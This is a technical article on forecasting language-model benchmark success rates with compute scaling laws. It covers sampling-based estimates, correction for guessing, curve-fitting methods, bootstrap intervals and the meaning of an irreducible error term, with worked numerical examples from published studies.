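The paper estimates that GSM8K alone took at least 81,000 A100-hours (an A100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip) and cost more than $112,000. Both figures are ten times too large, because the text gives 3.2 × 10^4 answers per problem but the formula below it uses 32 × 10^4. The paper's table of timings lists the seconds each model size needs to generate 128 answers, from 4 for the smallest to 36 for the largest, and the nine sizes add up to 114. Generating 32,000 answers to each of 128 problems takes 32,000 such batches per checkpoint, so with eight checkpoints per size the total is 8 × 32,000 × 114,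 or 29 million seconds. That is about 8,100 hours, or roughly $11,000 at the lowest price the paper quotes.

The reported 400 or 500 million answers per benchmark are also inconsistent with the setup, since nine model sizes, eight checkpoints, 128 problems and at most 32,768 answers per problem allow only about 302 million. Even 500 million GSM8K answers, spread evenly over the model sizes, would take only about 14,000 hours by the same timings. Generating the answers therefore probably took between 4,000 hours, for the minimum number of answers, and 14,000 hours.

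This is still a lot of computing for 128 school mathematics problems. The weakest models need the most answers, but they also take the least computing time per answer. By these timings, an answer from the 14-million-parameter model takes a ninth as much computing time as one from the 12-billion-parameter model.

### PassUntil

In 2023 Hu and colleagues proposed choosing the number of answers to sample for each problem based on its difficulty. They first tested four small public models on two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The tasks were very hard for these models, but with 10,000 random attempts they solved most of the problems at least once, which ordinary scoring had not shown.

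Their method, PassUntil, checks each answer as the model produces it and stops after r correct ones. If that takes K answers, the estimated pass rate is r/K. K may be only a few for an easy problem and thousands for a hard one. The team set r to 1 or 2 and capped the number of answers at about 100,000, so they could measure success rates of around 10^-5. On a few tasks, the smallest models never succeeded within that limit.

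Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is biased upward. If the true pass rate is 1% and r = 1, the estimate averages 4.7%, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate. With r = 2, it averages 1.9%. The relative error grows as the pass rate falls, so the bias inflates small models' pass rates most and flattens the curve. Using (r-1)/(K-1) removes the bias but requires r to be at least 2. The stopping rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used causes the same bias, but it is much smaller. With ten successes, the estimate is at most about 11% too high on average.

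The team used PassUntil measurements to forecast the success rates of its 2.4-billion-parameter model. In four tests, fitting a separate curve to each problem gave errors of 0.05%, 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true rate. The abstract highlights the smallest, which was on HumanEval. Fitting a single curve to the average gave errors between 9% and 21%. The 0.05% error was partly luck, because with one or two successes per problem, the measured rate is almost certainly off by more than 0.05%.

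PassUntil works only where guessing scores zero. Even free-text answers can be guessed when a model has thousands of attempts. In Emoji Movie, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could guess them by chance. GSM8K may have a similar weakness, since its answers are numbers, many of them small. Some of the successes at k = 10,000 could be lucky guesses.

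### Correcting for guessing

To correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, Krajewski and colleagues rescale the accuracy before taking the logarithm:

chance-corrected accuracy = (Q - Q_random) / (1 - Q_random)

Q_random is the expected accuracy from random guessing. With four options, Q_random is 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.25 is corrected to 0, 0.40 is corrected to 0.20, and 1 stays 1. If a model answered some questions correctly without guessing and guessed at random on the rest, its corrected accuracy would be the share it answered without guessing. The curve predicts corrected accuracy, so the forecaster has to convert the prediction back to get an ordinary score.

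Krajewski and colleagues estimated Q_random by training ten very small models, each with less than 10^17 FLOP, and averaging their scores on each multiple-choice benchmark. This is probably a better baseline than 1 divided by the number of options, because a model without any understanding does not choose evenly. It may pick short answers more often, for example, or always answer yes on a test where yes is more often correct. But even a tiny model may have learned something useful, and in that case the correction removes a little real ability.

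Near chance, the correction magnifies noise. The standard error of the corrected -ln Q is the standard error of the accuracy divided by Q - Q_random. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model with an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Without the correction, that is an error of 0.05 in -ln Q. With it, the error is 0.29. A mistake in Q_random matters as well: using 0.26 instead of 0.25 moves the corrected value by 0.21 for this model, but by only 0.06 for a model with an accuracy of 40%. A model that happens to score below chance gets a negative corrected accuracy, which has no logarithm. (Multiple-choice accuracy is also hard to predict for another reason, which is that it depends on how likely the model finds the wrong options.)

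### Leaving out weak runs

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the compute law only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because they had noticed that lower scores varied more and disturbed the fit.

The rule mostly discards the runs that used the least compute, and it removes more of the curve on some benchmarks than on others. Five points above chance is a corrected accuracy of 0.067 on questions with four answer options and 0.10 on questions with two. On HumanEval, where guessing scores zero, it means solving about 8 of the 164 problems. The fits therefore provide almost no information about very low success rates, where the logarithm was supposed to help most. Evidence that the law holds there must come from the heavy sampling by Hu and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues.

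Selecting runs by their scores can also bias the curve. A model with a true accuracy of 29% on 1,000 four-option questions is just under the 30% cutoff, but it has about a 24% chance of scoring at least 30% by luck. When it does, its average score is 30.8%. Keeping only the lucky runs makes the low-compute end of the curve too high, so the curve is too flat and the forecast is too low.

A simple example shows how large the error could be. If the compute law holds for this model family with E = 0 and α = 0.2, a line through the lucky score and an exact score at 100 times the compute gives an exponent of 0.17. The forecast for a model with another ten times the compute is then 59.1% instead of 60.9%. Fitting more runs would usually reduce the error.

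A cutoff on compute avoids most of this bias. The forecaster finds the compute budget above which models of this kind reliably beat chance, and keeps every run above it, whatever its score. The cutoff still excludes the low end of the curve, so the forecaster can't tell whether the law fails there.

### Rejecting benchmarks

Sometimes none of the small models produce a usable score. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill in tokens in a flexible order. The researchers trained ten model designs at five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and tested the best-sized model for each design and budget on eleven benchmarks. To check whether a benchmark separated better models from worse ones, they averaged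 its scores over the ten designs and examined how the average changed with compute.

On eight benchmarks it rose by much more than the standard error. The researchers rejected the other three, each for a different reason:

| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two words fits a sentence | Stayed at chance, with 50.8% at the largest budget against 50% for guessing |
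| BoolQ | Answer yes or no to a question about a passage | Fell as compute rose |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | Rose, but with only 100 questions each score had a standard error of 4.8 points |

Wang and colleagues used this check to compare designs, but it is also useful before fitting the compute law. Scores at chance have a corrected accuracy of about zero, so they show no trend to extrapolate. Falling scores contradict the law, because the predicted success rate can only rise when A and α are positive. COPA scores show a real trend but are very noisy. At an accuracy of 64%, the standard error of the corrected -ln Q is 0.34, and repeated sampling can't make up for having only 100 questions. Wang and colleagues calculated that COPA would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance in an average over nine benchmarks. The other eight all had standard errors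 of at most 2 points.

A rejection applies only to the range of compute tested. Krajewski and colleagues, whose largest model used nearly 400 times as much compute, did fit the law to WinoGrande. Scores on a benchmark may start to improve only at a scale that small runs don't reach, which is a problem for anyone with a small budget. And if researchers keep only benchmarks that rise steadily at small scale, a low average error on those benchmarks is no evidence that they could have predicted the rest.

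## Fitting the curve

The forecaster can fit -ln Q = E + A / C^α to the compute C and measured success rate Q of each run. If E is fixed at 0, a straight-line regression finds A and α exactly. If E is also fitted, a computer has to search for all three constants numerically.

### The straight-line fit

With E = 0, the law becomes ln(-ln Q) = ln A - α · ln C. For each run, let x = ln C and y = ln(-ln Q), and write x̄ and ȳ for their averages over the runs. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points:

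slope = Σ(x - x̄)(y - ȳ) / Σ(x - x̄)²

intercept = ȳ - slope · x̄

In the fitted line, α is minus the slope and A is exp(intercept). The line gives a value y at the target model's ln C, and undoing both logarithms gives the forecast, Q = exp(-exp(y)). On a multiple-choice benchmark, Q is the chance-corrected accuracy throughout and is converted to ordinary accuracy only at the end.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law this way because the solution is exact and has no settings to tune. They also extended the line to pass@k on programming problems:

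ln(-ln Q) = ln A - α · ln C + b · ln k + g · ln C · ln k

This equation has four constants but is still linear in them, so least squares works as before. The last term is there because extra attempts lowered -ln Q faster for models with more compute.

### Noisy scores near 0 and 1

Regression on y = ln(-ln Q) is sensitive to small errors in the success rate Q when Q is near 0 or 1. A small error in Q shifts y by about that error divided by Q · (-ln Q). This divisor is largest when Q is about 37% and shrinks to zero as Q approaches 0 or 1. The table shows how much an error of one percentage point in Q shifts y.

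| True Q | Measured Q | Shift in ln(-ln Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.03 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | -0.70 |

Ordinary least squares treats all three shifts as equally reliable. The shift at the top of the scale distorts the fit most, because the highest scores usually come from the largest runs, and a point at the end of a line changes its slope more than a point in the middle.

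In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) advise against fitting power laws by taking logarithms and running a linear regression, though they found the practice very common. The logarithm exaggerates errors at small values. Their warning is about taking one logarithm, but fitting the compute law this way requires taking two.

The problem can be reduced by weighting. Dividing the standard error of -ln Q given earlier, √((1-Q)/(nQ)) for n trials, by -ln Q gives the standard error of y. The right weight for each squared distance is one over the square of that:

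w = n · Q · (ln Q)² / (1 - Q)

By this formula, a model that scores 99% should get about 1/48 the weight of one that scores 50%, and a model that scores 0.1% should get about a tenth. Computing the weights from the fitted Q and repeating the fit once or twice is better than using the measured Q, because a lucky score would then also change its own weight. The formula covers only sampling noise. If scores would differ noticeably between repeated training runs, the variance between runs also belongs in the denominator, which makes the weights more even.

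A weighted straight-line fit seems a reasonable way to estimate two constants, despite the survey's advice. Anyone can reproduce it, which isn't true of many numerical searches.

### Searching for three constants

When E is free, no transformation that leaves E unknown makes the law a straight line. The forecaster chooses a measure of how badly a curve misses the points and has a program adjust E, A and α until the total is as small as possible. Many researchers use the Huber loss. For a miss of size r it equals

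r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ · (|r| - δ/2) if |r| > δ

so small misses count by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. This makes the fit robust, meaning that one bad run can't drag the whole curve towards itself. Krajewski and colleagues set δ to 0.001. Misses on benchmarks are usually much larger than that, so in practice they were minimising something close to the average absolute error. A miss of 0.1 then counts about ten times as much as a miss of 0.01, where squared error would count it a hundred times as much.

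The fit uses L-BFGS-B to minimise the error. This algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly moves downhill, using the slope of the error and an estimate of its curvature built up from recent steps. The L stands for "limited-memory", BFGS for the mathematicians Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, and the final B for bounds, which here can keep E from going below zero and A and α positive. The search stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.

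A local search finds a minimum of the fitting error that depends on where it starts and may not be the lowest. The error can also be nearly flat over a wide range of parameter values, because a larger α can offset a larger E. For example, with suitable values of A, a curve with E = 0 and α = 0.2 can stay within one percentage point of a curve with E = 0.2 and α = 0.26 over a hundredfold range of compute. A search that starts near either set of values may stop there.

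The usual remedy is to run the search from a grid of starting points and keep the result with the lowest error on the fitted runs, as Krajewski and colleagues did. Five values for each constant make 125 starts, which take little computing time for a formula this small. Measuring compute in units of, say, 10^21 FLOP also helps, because A is then the size of the compute-dependent term at 10^21 FLOP and no longer has to change enormously whenever α changes a little.

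There is a neat check for the compute law in particular. Once α is fixed, -ln Q is a linear function of 1/C^α, so ordinary regression gives the best E and A under squared error. Doing this for α = 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and plotting the error against α, shows at a glance whether there is one clear minimum or a long flat stretch. On a flat stretch the data do not determine E, whatever value the program prints. (Whether to free E in the first place is a separate decision.)

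Li and colleagues tested how the choice of starting points affects the fit of the Chinchilla loss formula, which has five constants. They first used 245 runs that other researchers had reconstructed from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. A search that began at Chinchilla's published constants ended almost exactly there, even though the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a law with lower error. On a second collection of models, four of the five ways of choosing starting points gave very similar laws. On the team's own models the results differed, and the team concluded that the problem has many local minima. The compute law has fewer constants and should be easier to fit, but a forecaster who starts from someone else's published values still risks ending up with nearly the same values.

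### A worked example

Krajewski and colleagues publish a table of fitted constants for their twelve benchmarks, but its column headings do not match the formula. For HumanEval, the table lists 0.8393 under "A" and 8.9600 under "alpha". With those values, A / C^α is practically zero for any real training run, which would mean that every model solves every problem.

The numbers make sense if the first column holds exp(slope) and the second holds the intercept, as though someone had exponentiated the wrong one of the two regression results. On that reading, HumanEval has

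α = -ln(0.8393) = 0.175 and A = exp(8.96) ≈ 7,785

At 10^22 FLOP, ln C is 50.657. The line gives y = 8.960 - 0.17519 × 50.657 = 0.086, so -ln Q = exp(0.086) = 1.09 and Q = exp(-1.09), or about 0.34. For GSM8K, the table's values of 0.6889 and 18.6285 convert to α = 0.373 and A ≈ 1.23 × 10^8, which give a success rate of 0.46 at 10^22 FLOP.

Other fits in the same paper support this reading. A different curve fitted to the same benchmarks gives 0.33 for HumanEval and 0.48 for GSM8K at 10^22 FLOP. Both exponents also fall inside the ranges implied by the law in parameters and tokens. When the token-to-parameter ratio is fixed, that law implies an exponent between β/2 and γ/2, which is 0.150 to 0.187 for HumanEval and 0.325 to 0.410 for GSM8K using the published values.

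Ten times the compute multiplies -ln Q by 10^(-0.175), or 0.67, on HumanEval and by 10^(-0.373), or 0.42, on GSM8K. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP therefore raises the predicted success rate from 34% to 48% on HumanEval and from 46% to 72% on GSM8K. Halving -ln Q takes about 52 times the compute on HumanEval but only 6.4 times on GSM8K. At 10^20 FLOP, the predicted success rate is higher on HumanEval (9%) than on GSM8K (1%), so someone comparing the two benchmarks at that scale would probably have wrongly expected more progress on HumanEval.

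ARC-Easy needs the extra conversion because it is a multiple-choice test. Its constants are α = 0.184 and A = exp(8.4951), which give a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.644 at 10^22 FLOP. The tiny models scored 0.2918 on average, so the ordinary accuracy is 0.2918 + 0.7082 × 0.644, or 75%. With ten times the compute, it is 82%.

### The broken neural scaling law

A pure power law has one slope on a log-log plot. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and three co-authors proposed a more flexible curve, the broken neural scaling law, whose slope can change. Krajewski and colleagues tried it on the success rate itself, with one change of slope:

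Q = a + b · C^(-c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁f)

(These letters are unrelated to the a and b used earlier.) When C is far below d, the long bracket is close to 1 and Q is roughly a + b · C^(-c₀). When C is far above d, the bracket behaves like (C/d)^(-c₁), so the exponent of C changes from -c₀ to -(c₀ + c₁). d sets where the curve bends, f controls how gradual the bend is, b sets the size of the varying part, and a is the value that Q approaches if that part shrinks to zero. For a success rate that rises towards a, b is negative.

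This form has six constants, compared with two for the compute law with E = 0, and each further bend adds three. The extra constants are useful when the curve of scores bends in a way that the compute law can't fit, but estimating them requires data, especially on both sides of the bend.

In the published fits, all twelve values of d, the compute at which the curve bends, lie above the 3.77 × 10^22 FLOP of the largest run, and eleven are 7 to 26 times as large. The data therefore include at most the beginning of each bend. Several values of d are also identical to all five printed digits across unrelated benchmarks. For example, HellaSwag, WebQS (questions that people typed into a search engine) and GSM8K all have 5.9625 × 10^23. Most likely, the search hardly moved d from a shared starting value because the error barely depended on it. The team used basin-hopping, which alternates random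 jumps with downhill searches to escape local minima, but this doesn't help when d barely affects the error.

The next table compares the two curves, calculated from the published constants.

| Compute (FLOP) | HumanEval, compute law | HumanEval, broken law | GSM8K, compute law | GSM8K, broken law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 9% | 9% | 1% | -1% |
| 10^21 | 20% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| 10^22 | 34% | 33% | 46% | 48% |
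| 10^23 | 48% | 45% | 72% | 88% |
| 10^24 | 61% | 53% | 87% | 122% |

The curves are almost the same within the range of the runs but separate quickly beyond it. On GSM8K, the broken law passes 100% at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and approaches a limit of 152%. On HumanEval, its limit is 57%. The broken law does not keep Q between 0 and 1, whereas the compute law does so automatically. One could add bounds to the fit or apply the broken law to -ln Q, but the forecaster still would not know where the bend is.

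Overfitting is a greater risk when there are fewer runs. With only six, a curve with six constants can pass through or very close to every point, and so fit the noise. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the papers that report how many points they fitted used from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. On held-out models, the broken law was slightly less accurate than the compute law on average, though it did better on some benchmarks.

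Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the broken law to several inputs in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. Their formula lets parameters, data, training steps, inference steps and settings such as the learning rate vary at once, and it reduces to a broken law when only one input changes. They report considerably more accurate extrapolation than with other formulas on a collection of tasks that includes downstream ones, the category that covers benchmarks. Their argument that adding relevant inputs can only reduce uncertainty about the result holds if the relationship is known. When it has to be estimated from a few dozen runs, each additional constant also adds uncertainty, so the formula suits large collections of varied runs better than a small family trained with one recipe.

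### Checking the residuals

After fitting a straight line, the forecaster should plot the residuals of ln(-ln Q), the differences between the measured and fitted values, against ln C. If the law holds, they scatter around zero without a pattern. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) recommends looking for trends in the residuals of loss curves before committing a larger budget, since a trend can show that the slope or the floor is changing.

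The shape of the trend in the residuals suggests its cause. If E is positive, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. The line then falls too fast, so the forecast success rate is too high. If the residuals are instead negative at the ends and positive in the middle, the slope is getting steeper and the forecast success rate is too low.

The earlier example of a benchmark with one easy and one hard problem has the second pattern. Its -ln Q fell from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.55 and then 0.35 over three tenfold increases in compute. A straight line through the logarithms of these values explains 93% of the variance, but the residuals are -0.08, +0.08, +0.09 and -0.09. After another tenfold increase, the line predicts a success rate of 75%, while the true rate is 82%.

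Four points are too few to show a pattern reliably when the data are noisy. A residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 3.5 percentage points when the success rate is 50% but only about one when it is 90%, so converting residuals back into success rates helps show whether they matter. If one run is far from the rest, the best response is to retrain it with a different random seed. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to fall on the same side of the curve, so a cluster of them there may reflect a single unlucky run rather than a bend.

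### Bootstrap intervals

A forecast should come with a range. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals, which they suggest computing with the bootstrap. The bootstrap imitates training a different set of models. From n runs, the forecaster draws n at random with replacement, so some runs repeat and others are left out, then refits the curve and records the forecast. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the forecasts form a 90% interval for the curve at the target's compute. The target model's score will also deviate from the curve, and the interval can include this deviation if the forecaster adds a randomly drawn residual to each forecast.

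Each repetition has to include every step that depended on the data, such as the search over starting points and any cutoff on scores. If each run has several checkpoints, the forecaster should draw whole runs, since treating related checkpoints as independent makes the interval too narrow. The benchmark's problems are also a sample, so the forecaster can redraw them too, using the same redrawn set for every model.

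The method fails when there are very few runs. With five runs, about one draw in ten contains only one or two distinct runs, and a line through two points fits them perfectly even if it is wrong.

For the straight-line fit, a formula shows how the uncertainty grows. If s is the typical scatter of the runs around the line and x* is the target's ln C, the standard error for a single new model is

s · √(1 + 1/n + (x* - x̄)² / Σ(x - x̄)²)

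Suppose nine runs, evenly spaced in log compute from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, follow the HumanEval curve from the worked example with a scatter of 0.05 in ln(-ln Q).

| Target compute (FLOP) | Forecast | Standard error of ln(-ln Q) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 48% | 0.074 | 43% to 53% |
| 10^24 | 61% | 0.094 | 56% to 67% |
| 10^25 | 72% | 0.116 | 67% to 77% |

If models attempt each of 164 problems only once, the scatter could realistically be twice as large, which would make the intervals about twice as wide. The standard error grows with distance, as Zhao and Ren also find for loss, yet the interval for the success rate stays about ten points wide. The curve with E = 0 has to approach 100%, which compresses the interval at high compute. Zhao and Ren point out that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to that of the other constants. Neither the formula nor the bootstrap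 accounts for the curve having the wrong shape. A bootstrap of the two-problem benchmark would produce an interval around 75% without showing that the line was bending.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

The same training runs can yield different scaling laws depending on how the fit is done. Li and colleagues refitted loss laws to three collections of language models, changing one decision at a time, and every decision they examined affected the result. Leaving out models with more than about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the predicted best token-to-parameter ratio. Switching between the Huber loss, squared error and absolute error mattered less than most other choices, but still produced a wide range of recommended amounts of training data. Many optimisers gave similar results, and there was no evident pattern among those that did not.

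Studies disagree somewhat about whether to include checkpoints from the middle of training in the fit. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a study of 485 published models and more than 1,000 fitted laws, favours including them. Li and colleagues found that including them sometimes made the fits more stable, but not reliably.

The danger for benchmark forecasts is probably smaller than these experiments suggest. They mostly compared the recommended model size and amount of data, which can shift a lot with little effect on the predicted loss, because the loss is nearly flat around the best split. The formula also had five constants, and according to the survey, fitting fewer at a time is usually more stable. But nobody has run the same comparisons on the compute law, where the double logarithm and the correction for guessing require additional decisions.

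Readers often can't check which decisions an analyst made. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 28 describe how they fitted their curves, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide scores or model checkpoints. A forecaster can at least publish the scores and code, and refit the curve in a few reasonable ways, such as with and without weights, with another error measure, and without the smallest or largest run. If the forecasts differ by more than the width of the bootstrap interval, the interval is too narrow.

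## The irreducible term: what it means and when to include it

A positive irreducible term E implies a success ceiling of exp(-E), which is below 100%. The term may reflect errors in the benchmark or a limit of the models that supplied the data. It may also be an artefact of fitting a curve to too short a range of compute. The fitted value doesn't show which of these is the cause, so identifying it requires other evidence.

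### Where a ceiling can come from

The simplest cause is a wrong answer in the marking key. Suppose a share m of the problems have wrong keys, so that nobody gets credit for solving them, and the success rate on the remaining problems is exp(-A/C^α). The overall success rate is then (1 - m) · exp(-A/C^α), and taking the negative logarithm gives

-ln Q = -ln(1 - m) + A / C^α

If a fraction m of the answer keys are wrong, the irreducible term in the compute law is E = -ln(1 - m), which is close to m when m is small. For example, E is 0.051 when 5% of the keys are wrong. Ambiguous problems lower the ceiling on the success rate less than wrong keys do. If a perfect model would match the key half the time on ambiguous problems, they lower the ceiling by half their share of the benchmark.

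On multiple-choice tests, correcting for guessing enlarges the effect of wrong answer keys. If a model picks the right answer whenever it knows it and otherwise guesses, the ceiling on its chance-corrected accuracy is 1 - m/(1 - Q_random), where m is the fraction of wrong keys. With 5% wrong keys, the ceiling is 93% for questions with four options and 90% for questions with two, compared with 95% for ordinary accuracy.

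A family of models can also have a ceiling on a benchmark that contains no errors. The models that Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web pages, made no progress in mathematics over more than three orders of magnitude of compute. A curve fitted to their scores would have a ceiling near zero because of the training data. Zhao and Ren likewise note that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the floor and the slope of a loss curve.

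Model size can create a ceiling too. If a developer keeps the number of parameters N fixed and only adds training tokens D, the law in parameters and tokens becomes

-ln Q = (E + a/N^β) + b/D^γ

The whole bracket now acts as an irreducible term. With E = 0 and a/N^β = 0.7, success levels off at 50%. If β = 0.4, a model ten times as large would level off at 76%. Zhao and Ren plot this behaviour for the Pythia models' loss on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The small models level off as training continues, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving.

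A fit can also show a ceiling where none exists. For example, half the problems in a benchmark might follow -ln Q = C^(-0.3), while the other half, which are much harder, follow -ln Q = 20 · C^(-0.3). Both halves approach 100% as compute grows, but between C = 1 and C = 100 almost all the progress is on the easy half. A curve that passes exactly through the benchmark scores at C = 1, 10 and 100 has E = 0.66, which implies a ceiling of 52%.

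| Relative compute | True success rate | Curve through the first three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 39% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | 51% |

The scores improved more slowly because the models had fewer easy problems left to solve. The first three scores alone are also consistent with a benchmark in which half the answer keys are wrong.

### Twelve benchmarks with and without E

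Krajewski and colleagues leave E out of their main formula because they assume that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. They acknowledge that mislabelled and ambiguous questions may prevent this, and in an appendix they repeat the fits with E as a free parameter.

Both versions used runs of up to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict larger ones, which had less than seven times as much compute. The table shows the mean absolute error on the larger runs, in percentage points.

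| Benchmark | Error with E = 0 | Error with E free | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 1.43 | 1.000 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.000 |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.000 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.903 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 0.79 | 0.912 |
| WinoGrande | 1.19 | 1.22 | 0.776 |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 0.28 | 0.510 |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 2.90 | 1.000 |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 1.70 | 0.947 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 6.35 | 1.000 |
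| HumanEval | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.000 |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| Average | 2.03 | 1.50 | |

The average error fell by about a quarter, but not all of the drop came from E. On the seven benchmarks with a ceiling of 1, E is zero in both versions, so the formula is the same and the errors should match. Most of them differ, probably because the team also switched from straight-line regression to a numerical search. On LBPP, for example, the error fell by 0.84 points even though E is zero.

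That gives a rough idea of how large an improvement has to be before it counts as evidence for E. HellaSwag improved by 2.19 points, WebQS by 1.38 and PIQA by 1.27, all clearly more than 0.84. LAMBADA's improvement of 0.88 is borderline, and WinoGrande got slightly worse. A fair test would fit both versions with the same method.

A fitted ceiling of 1 is weak evidence that a benchmark has no errors. The search could not return a ceiling above 1, so it returned 1 whenever the scores showed no sign of levelling off. A few wrong answer keys would hardly affect the curve for a benchmark like LBPP, where all the models scored low.

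Krajewski and colleagues consider the ceilings for PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA meaningful. They consider those for WinoGrande and WebQS unlikely to be correct, because the fitted runs were far from a perfect score on both. Yet a ceiling of 51% greatly improved the forecast for WebQS. The larger models scored only about 23%, so the forecast did not depend on where the curve would level off. The extra constant let the curve bend a little, which was enough for a short extrapolation. An accurate forecast at seven times the compute therefore doesn't validate the ceiling.

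The appendix also doesn't make clear whether the ceilings are corrected for chance. The team fitted multiple-choice benchmarks on chance-corrected accuracy but describes the ceilings only as maximum achievable accuracy. If PIQA's 0.903 is a corrected value, the ordinary ceiling is 95.4% and the implied share of wrong answer keys is 4.6%. If it is an ordinary accuracy, the share is 9.7%. For HellaSwag, the corresponding shares are 6.6% and 8.8%. The team recommends comparing these ceilings with a count of faulty questions, which requires knowing which scale they are on.

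Adding E also did nothing for the worst forecast. GSM8K had the largest error in both versions, and its fitted E was zero.

### Ceilings of 14% and 2% on GSM8K

The Pythia fits by Schaeffer and colleagues gave much lower ceilings for single attempts at GSM8K. E was about 2 in the compute law and 3.87 in the law in parameters and tokens, so the ceilings are 13.5% and 2.1%.

Other models have easily passed both figures. The larger runs of Krajewski and colleagues, which used between about 6 × 10^21 and 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, averaged roughly 58% on GSM8K, judging by the ratio of their absolute to relative errors. Their fitted curve gives 56% at the compute of the Pythia model that used the most. GPT-4 scored 92%, according to OpenAI's 2023 report, and later models have scored above 95%.

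These results are not directly comparable. Mathematical reasoning made up a tenth of the training data in the Apple runs, while Pythia was trained on the Pile, a more general dataset. GPT-4's training data included some of GSM8K's training problems, and OpenAI showed the model worked examples before each question. Schaeffer and colleagues used 128 of the problems and sampled at a temperature of 1, which makes an error somewhere in a long solution more likely. Differences in prompting probably also explain part of the gap.

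Still, the comparison shows that an E of 2 or 3.87 cannot be a property of GSM8K. If a model can score 92%, then at most 8% of the problems are unsolvable under the marking used, apart from lucky matches, so wrong answer keys can contribute no more than about 0.083 to E. The same bound is easy to calculate for any benchmark on which some model has scored well.

The two laws imply very different limits for Pythia. The compute law's rounded constants are E = 2, A = 1,000 and α = 0.12, which give a ceiling of 13.5% and a success rate of about 1.7% for the model trained with the most compute. On that curve, ten times the compute would raise the rate to only 2.8%, and reaching 10% would take about ten million times the compute, so the ceiling is much too far beyond the data for any Pythia model to test. The other law's ceiling is 2.1%, just above what the same model already achieves, so under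 that law the family has little room left to improve.

The two ceilings differ by a factor of six, although the two laws should share one E. E therefore summarises, at most, how slowly these models improved at GSM8K with this training data and sampling method over the range of compute tested. It is useful for drawing the curve within that range, but it is not evidence that a larger model, even one trained with the same recipe, would stop at 2% or 14%.

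### Why E is hard to estimate

Over a hundredfold range of compute, as mentioned earlier, a higher exponent can offset a higher E, but the forecasts diverge further out. Consider two curves, the first with a ceiling of 74% and the second with no ceiling below 100%:

-ln Q = 0.3 + 2 · C^(-0.25)

-ln Q = 2.3 · C^(-0.196)

| Relative compute | With E = 0.3 | With E = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
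| 10 | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 86% |

The curves differ by less than one percentage point up to a relative compute of 100. If a model answers 1,000 questions once each and gets 24% right, its score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a single run in the middle of the range would not be enough to tell the curves apart. The forecasts differ by eight points at a relative compute of 10,000 and by sixteen at 1,000,000.

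This is because E makes up only a small part of -ln Q while success rates are low. On the first curve, the compute-dependent term is still more than twice as large as E at a relative compute of 100, and equals E only at about 2,000. Below that, a lower exponent can flatten the curve in much the same way as E does.

A formula for three runs makes the problem easier to see. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the values of -ln Q at three compute budgets, each the same multiple of the one before. Under the compute law, subtracting E from each value leaves numbers that shrink by a constant factor, so (y₂ - E)² = (y₁ - E)(y₃ - E). Solving for E gives

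E = (y₁y₃ - y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ - 2y₂)

With the exact values from the first curve at 1, 10 and 100, the formula gives E = 0.3. If the middle model scores one point too high, 25.1% instead of 24.1%, the estimate of E rises to 0.49 and the implied ceiling drops from 74% to 61%. If it scores one point too low, the estimate is slightly negative, so a search that keeps E at or above zero would give a ceiling of 100%.

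The forecast also changes. At a relative compute of 10,000, the true success rate is 61%, but the forecast is 55% with the lucky middle score and about 69% with the unlucky one. More runs would reduce this sensitivity if their errors are independent. Extending the range to larger runs is more effective, because the curves diverge at high compute.

A bootstrap can show when the data do not determine E. If the refitted curves have ceilings scattered between 60% and 100%, the forecaster should not report a single ceiling as a finding.

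### When to include E

Fixing E at zero avoids this instability but introduces a bias when there is a ceiling. In the example, a straight-line fit with E = 0 predicts 69% at a relative compute of 10,000, which is eight points too high. A one-point error in the middle score moves that forecast by a quarter of a point. With E free, the forecast is right or nearly right on average, but the same error moves it by six to eight points. With three runs, neither choice is clearly better, and which to prefer depends on how low the ceiling is likely to be.

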